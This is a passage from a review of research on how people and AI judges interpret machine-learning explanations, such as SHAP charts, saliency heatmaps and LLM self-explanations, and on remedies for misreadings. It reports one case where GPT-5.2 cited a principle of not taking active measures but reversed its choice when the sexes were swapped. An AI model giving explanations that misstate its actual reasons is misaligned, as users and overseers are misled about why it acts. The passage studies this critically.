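Chen and colleagues had people use a model's explanation to infer the model's answers to related questions, excluding questions on which the explanation had no bearing. An explanation's *precision* is the share of these inferences that matched the model's real answers. On yes-or-no questions, precision was 81 to 84% for GPT-4 and about 77% for GPT-3.5. It barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanation (about 0.02), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more informative. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the test to news summaries, where a reader can predict that a summary will mention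 an event but not its wording.

Chen and colleagues didn't test how well people predict the answers without an explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) did, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Considering each question twice may explain some of that increase, but confidence rose out of proportion to accuracy.

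The volunteers' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, volunteers had to guess. Some also gave up a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail, such as a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may explain themselves better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two respects. Other AI models predicted the answers with and without the explanations. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

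$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model.

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some information about their own decisions. They also gave the predictors explanations written by a different model that had reached the same answer. These helped almost as much, with the models' own explanations ahead by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

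For 5 to 15% of the explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than steer it into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men.

Words can also express the information in a heatmap. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned feature attributions into sentences and compared them with models' own explanations. An AI judge predicted how three models would answer questions about short passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved the judge's accuracy.

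| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Names the most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Quotes the most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Attribution evidence rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Naming the highlighted word added nothing, and fluent prose added little. The step-by-step reasoning worked best, but much of it was about the passage rather than the model. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

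Explanations in words are attractive because they can link a behaviour to its cause, but they may also leave out that link. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd model behaviour from real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. AI predictors had to judge which edits would change the behaviour. One of their tools described a model's internal activity in words, but it didn't improve their predictions. Its descriptions usually covered both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

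### Written summaries of SHAP charts

Developers can also keep the chart and have a language model describe it. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, built software that sends SHAP scores and charts to ChatGPT, along with background on the attributes and the intended reader. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated three versions of the explanation from 1 to 5.

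| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with tailored text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

These ratings measure only perceived understanding, because nobody was tested on the model. Laypeople rated their confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning much higher with the tailored text (3.8) than with the chart alone (1.6). But confidence also rose among Hong and Roth's volunteers, whose accuracy hardly improved.

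ChatGPT sometimes misread the charts. It confused the average prediction for all patients with the prediction for one patient, so the researchers added definitions to its instructions.

Even the tailored text goes beyond the chart. The chart shows that one patient's level of GGT, a liver enzyme, raised the predicted risk by 0.20. The text adds that the high level is "possibly due to alcohol use", which may be medically reasonable, but a SHAP score can't show why the level is high. Readers of heatmaps usually make inferences that go beyond the explanation themselves, but here the software supplies one in fluent prose, next to the real result.

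Studies that test understanding can find smaller benefits. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people answered questions about diagrams of causes and effects. Adding a story was modestly associated with higher accuracy, and helped most clearly with one type of question.

### AI models in place of human readers

Several of these studies used AI judges because experiments with people are slow and expensive, but plausible explanations can mislead AI judges too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 AI models judged answers to questions about images. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw a plausible one.

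The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. On average, the explanations made them more willing to accept any answer, but did not clearly change how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. An evaluation that reports only accuracy would not show this greater willingness to accept answers.

AI judges can be swayed by an explanation, as people can, but that doesn't make them good substitutes for people. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, explanations improved a stronger AI judge's accuracy by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30, compared with two points for people. The judges could decline to guess, so some of their improvement may have come from answering more often. Still, a researcher who tested only the judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people. On questions people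 also answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, although there were just two possible answers.

Chen and colleagues had better results in 2023, when GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But both were asked to work out what logically followed from an explanation. An AI judge may do that well and still predict poorly what people will conclude, especially when their conclusion doesn't follow.

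## Whether misreadings can be prevented or corrected

A software team that finds users misreading its heatmaps can make the display clearer, add information, correct users' assumptions or train users. Making the display clearer tests the workload view, adding information tests the missing-information view, and correcting assumptions tests the projection view.

### Changing the display

Schuff and colleagues tried two displays that changed how the words' importance scores were presented, but not the scores themselves. In their third study, each of the 60 participants rated words in 50 sentences with an ordinary heatmap, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars.

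The corrected colours were based on the statistical model from the first study, which uses a word's colour, length, sentiment and other properties to predict how important it will seem. Software lightened the words people were likely to overrate and darkened those they were likely to underrate. It repeated this many times, because recolouring one word also affects how its neighbours look. The bars were all equally wide and were separate from the text.

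| What distorted the ratings | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Replaced by a different distortion, about as bad | Removed |
| Order of sentences | Removed | No significant difference from the heatmap |
| Colour compared with the rest of the sentence | Not removed | Not removed |

The researchers had expected bars to solve the last problem because a bar, unlike a shade of red, has a fixed top and bottom to measure against. The apparent success with sentence order is also less certain, because order had no significant effect on ratings of the ordinary heatmap in this study either, so there may have been little to correct.

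A more basic drawback of corrected colours is that they deliberately misrepresent the scores to suit an average reader, so someone who compares the shades carefully will get a wrong answer. Neither display corrects for people's beliefs. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the effect of a word's sentiment varies more from person to person, so software would have to learn each reader's habits before it could correct for them.

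With photos, designers also have to decide how much of the map to show. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, first presented in 2023, compared three displays. A mask shows only the parts of the photo whose importance is above a cut-off, contours mark levels of importance like the lines on a hiking map, and a heatmap shows every value. Ninety people took part, 30 for each display. In each of 60 trials, they saw nine versions of one Grad-CAM map, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and selected all the versions that fitted a particular object.

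People accepted more versions when the map and the object overlapped more. Overlap here is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. When it rose by 0.25, people accepted about two more of the nine versions with contours or heatmaps, but only about one more with masks. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps and another accepted three masks. The first seems to have ignored the faint colour around the bear, which a mask shows as strongly as the rest.

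People were also more forgiving of maps that were too big than of maps that were too small. On average, they accepted 3.6 versions that spilled over the edges of the object and 2.4 that covered only part of it. If a network relies on a dog and much of the lawn, readers may therefore decide that the map fits the dog and ignore the lawn.

The study can't show which display leads to the fewest misreadings, because a map that fits the object isn't necessarily right about the network. A faithful map of the network that relied on a tennis ball should fit the dog badly, and a display that made people more willing to accept that map would hide the network's reliance on the ball. Neither study asked people how the model had used the highlighted words or regions, so both test the workload view only at the stage of seeing what is on the map. Labarta and colleagues' colour schemes were also meant to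 help at that stage, but people's judgements stayed close to chance.

### Charts that people understood better and trusted less

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that people who understood a biased model better trusted it less. They showed 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, charts explaining seven loan decisions. The model had learned from census data, and in a test it approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants answered questions about each chart, such as which attribute mattered most, and rated how fair the model was and how much they trusted it.

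In the first part, each person saw one of six types of chart. People who saw LIME's bar charts understood the most, averaging 41.2 for comprehension and 50.2 for trust in the model. People who saw curves showing how the output would change if one attribute varied understood much less, averaging 23.9, but trusted the model most, averaging 58.3. Across all participants, comprehension and trust were negatively correlated (−0.28).

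The researchers then estimated how much of this link ran through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of comprehension on trust:

$$0.27\times(-2.35)\approx-0.63.$$

The remaining direct effect was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that people who understood the charts trusted the model less because they noticed it was unfair.

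But people who already distrust algorithms might read charts more carefully. To find out what caused what, Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments, each changing one thing between two groups. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values added to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
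| Fairer model shown in the same kind of chart | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Chart redesigned to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Adding the values made the curves easier to understand and lowered trust. In the second experiment, trust was higher when the model treated men and women, and older and younger people, more equally, which shows that clear charts don't just make people suspicious of everything. In the third, both groups saw the same model, but one group's chart had extra curves that appeared under the mouse, while the other group's had no axes. People with the extra curves understood the model almost as well but noticed less bias and trusted it more.

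Lower trust was the right outcome in the first experiment because the model was unfair. A company that chose its charts by how much users trusted the model would have picked the version that people understood less. The third experiment shows that a company could also deliberately raise trust without making the model fairer.

The causal evidence has some weaknesses. For the ordinary curves, the researchers reused answers from the first part of the study, so the two groups may have differed in more than the chart they saw. The fairer model was also a different type from the original. Self-interest affected trust more than any change in the table did. People trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one.

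What the comprehension scores measured is also debatable. A tutorial taught people to judge an attribute's importance by how much its curve rose and fell, but Xuan and colleagues counted much the same inference as a mistake in the interviews about Alex's credit limit. Both can be right, because "important" can refer to how much an attribute could change the score or to how much its current value contributed. Readers can't tell which meaning applies unless someone explains it.

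### Adding a disclaimer or a second chart

A note under the chart could state the explanation's limits. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, give the example of a model that predicts diabetes, where a note could say that the explanation applies only to this patient and doesn't show that glucose is the most important factor for everyone. They doubt that notes are enough, because any explanation leaves out so much that a full list of its limits would overwhelm people and still not tell them what they wanted to know.

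People may also stop reading a note that never changes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed disclaimer on a chatbot's advice and warns that its effect may fade as people get used to it. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people may even take a statement such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and keep relying on the system. Both claims are expectations about AI advice in general, not results from experiments with heatmaps.

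Xuan, Sokol and colleagues propose adding a second explanation that corrects the most likely misreading of the first. For example, if a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual explanation might correct this by showing that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise together would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual could suggest that those two factors matter most, and the attribution corrects that misreading.

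To choose such pairs, they suggest calculating how much the second explanation $Y$ adds to the first explanation $X$:

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of understandable information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount that the two share. If $Y$ contains ten pieces of information and three are already in $X$, it adds seven. More is not always better, because people need some overlap to see how the explanations are connected. The proposal had not yet been through a user study.

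*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) shows a model's rules alongside feature attributions from three methods, so that disagreements become visible. Three specialists found this useful, but the one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble connecting the rules to the attributions. The display also makes a new mistake possible. A large square means that many rules mention a range of values, but a reader could easily think that the range has a large effect on the prediction.

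The interviews about Alex showed how a second chart can strengthen a misreading. One participant saw that Alex's number of loans was at the peak of its curve and concluded that it had raised the score. The counterfactual explanation didn't list the number of loans among the changes Alex should make, which the participant took as confirmation. Neither chart showed how much the number of loans had contributed to the score.

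### Correcting the inference before answering the question

Education researchers have found that people often keep a misconception after reading the correct answer. Texts work better if they name the misconception, explain why it is wrong and then give the correct account. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot on this principle, the Explanation Navigator. If someone looking at Alex's curves asks which attribute mattered most, it goes through four steps:

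1. It works out what the person wants to know, which here is a ranking of the attributes.
2. It compares this with a stored description of the chart, which covers its purpose, how the software calculates it and what it can't show.
3. It explains that each curve varies one attribute and keeps the others fixed, so the curves can't rank the attributes.
4. It displays a feature attribution, which does rank the attributes, and explains why this is the right chart for the question.

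A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary software calculates the charts, which reduces the risk of invented numbers.

The researchers tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom had little familiarity with AI. About half saw feature attributions as bars, and the others saw curves. For each type of chart, one group received only the chart and a short note on what it shows. A second used a chatbot that stopped after the third step, so it warned people about unsupported conclusions but didn't supply the missing information. A third used the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

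Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The chart contained the answers to four of these questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that response when it was correct.

| Chart | Chart and short note | Warning only | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
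| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All differences between groups were statistically significant. People who used the Navigator also scored about 13 points higher than the first group on questions the chart could answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

The warnings helped even though they contained no new information about the applicant, which supports the idea from the interviews that people went wrong partly because of what they assumed about the chart. The full Navigator helped more, so the added information was useful too. It is less obvious why a second chart should help people recognise the limits of the first, but Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two makes those limits clearer.

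No group received the extra charts without the warnings, so the experiment can't show whether the charts alone would have been enough. The evidence that they wouldn't have been comes from the nine interviews. People with a chatbot also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes compared with ten, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time with the charts. The two chatbot groups are easier to compare with each other because they spent similar times in conversation, 6.4 and 7.4 minutes.

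The Navigator's main weakness outside an experiment is that it responds only to questions. Participants were required to ask questions, and 77.5% of those went beyond what the chart could answer, so the chatbot had plenty to correct. In ordinary use, someone who is sure that a network recognised a dog's ears has no reason to ask. The chatbot's stored descriptions also include the mistakes people made in the interviews, so it is best prepared for misreadings its designers already know about.

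### Teaching people to read explanations

Training might prevent misreadings, but it may have to be specific. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt, in which an AI helped them decide what was safe to eat. Some participants received explanations of the AI's predictions, and some received a lesson on how the AI worked. The explanations improved people's performance, but the lesson had no detectable effect, and neither did people's existing knowledge of AI or mushrooms. Because the lesson was about the AI, a course on reading explanations might still help.

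Practice with well-chosen examples looks more promising. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people interpreted LIME and SHAP explanations more accurately after studying more, and more varied, examples. Examples the model had misclassified particularly helped people learn to predict its behavior. For the dog networks, a teacher could include dogs in hats and dogs with shaved heads. This training also gives people information they lacked, so its success wouldn't show that they had only needed practice.

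A course would also have to correct mistakes that experts make. Sarpong and Commey list several from published papers, including the claim that raising an attribute by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. Suppose a model adds $1,000 to a person's predicted income for every year of age, and the average person in the data is 40. For a 50-year-old, SHAP would give age an attribution of $10,000, because the person is ten years older than average. One more year would add $1,000, but a reader who made this mistake would expect it to add $10,000.

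Sarpong and Commey also list the mistake of treating an attribute that matters to the model as one that matters in the world. They point out that this conclusion requires a separate model of causes and effects. A course could teach this as a rule, but people would also need to remember it when a chart seems to confirm what they already believe about incomes.

It is uncertain how long any of these gains last. Xuan and colleagues tested people minutes after they had used the chatbot, on the same type of chart. Participants may have memorised that curves can't rank attributes but not understood why. If so, they might make a similar mistake with a heatmap the next day.

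### Screening designs with simulated readers

Testing every new design on hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers have built programs that imitate readers. *CoAX* describes one that simulates people's strategies for reading feature attributions. A designer can run it on a new chart before recruiting anyone. If a strategy fails, for instance because the bars don't show a direction, the designer can see which one and fix the chart.

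Rawshan and colleagues did something similar for people who were trying to flip a model's classification. Their program was better at predicting which attribute people would change than either random choice or the assumption that people choose attributes in proportion to their importance to the model. *Graphical Perception* includes a statistical model that predicts whether people will say that a map fits an object in a photo. A prototype displays the prediction beside the slider that sets the map's cut-off.

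Language models can also stand in for people when explanations are tested. *ConSim* (2025) used them to test concept-based explanations at a scale that would be impractical with people. It treats the results as an approximation that can justify a study with people but can't replace one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users of AI agents with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and calls the simulated users unreliable proxies.

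The statistical model predicted that the corrected colours for text would remove between 84% and 100% of the distortion in three example sentences, but when people used them, most of the distortions remained and a new one appeared. A design that fails with simulated readers may not be worth testing further, but one that succeeds still has to be tested on people. Those tests should include questions that the explanation can't answer, because a simulated reader may never make the unsupported inferences that people do.

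### Costs and remaining mistakes

Seven minutes with a chatbot may be worthwhile for someone whose loan application was rejected, but a radiologist with dozens of scans to read couldn't spend that long on each. Warnings can also make a product seem worse. People who received only warnings rated the same bar chart as less detailed than people who received no warnings did. The full Navigator avoided this drop, but it requires a second explanation that contains the answer.

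For a photo, there may be no suitable second explanation. If someone asks whether the network used the shape of the dog's ears or the colour of its fur, another ordinary heatmap won't help. Concept maps might, but the experiment with borders didn't test them on this kind of question. Without a second explanation to offer, the chatbot could only warn people that the heatmap doesn't contain the answer, and warnings alone helped less than the full Navigator.

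Even with the full Navigator, people got more than a third of the questions that the chart couldn't answer wrong. The experiment also used tables of named attributes, which are easier to discuss than patches of a photo. None of the experiments with these remedies tested whether people stop believing that a network recognised the ears just because the heatmap shows red on the head. None showed how to keep a reader's opinion of a word from affecting how important they think it was to the model.
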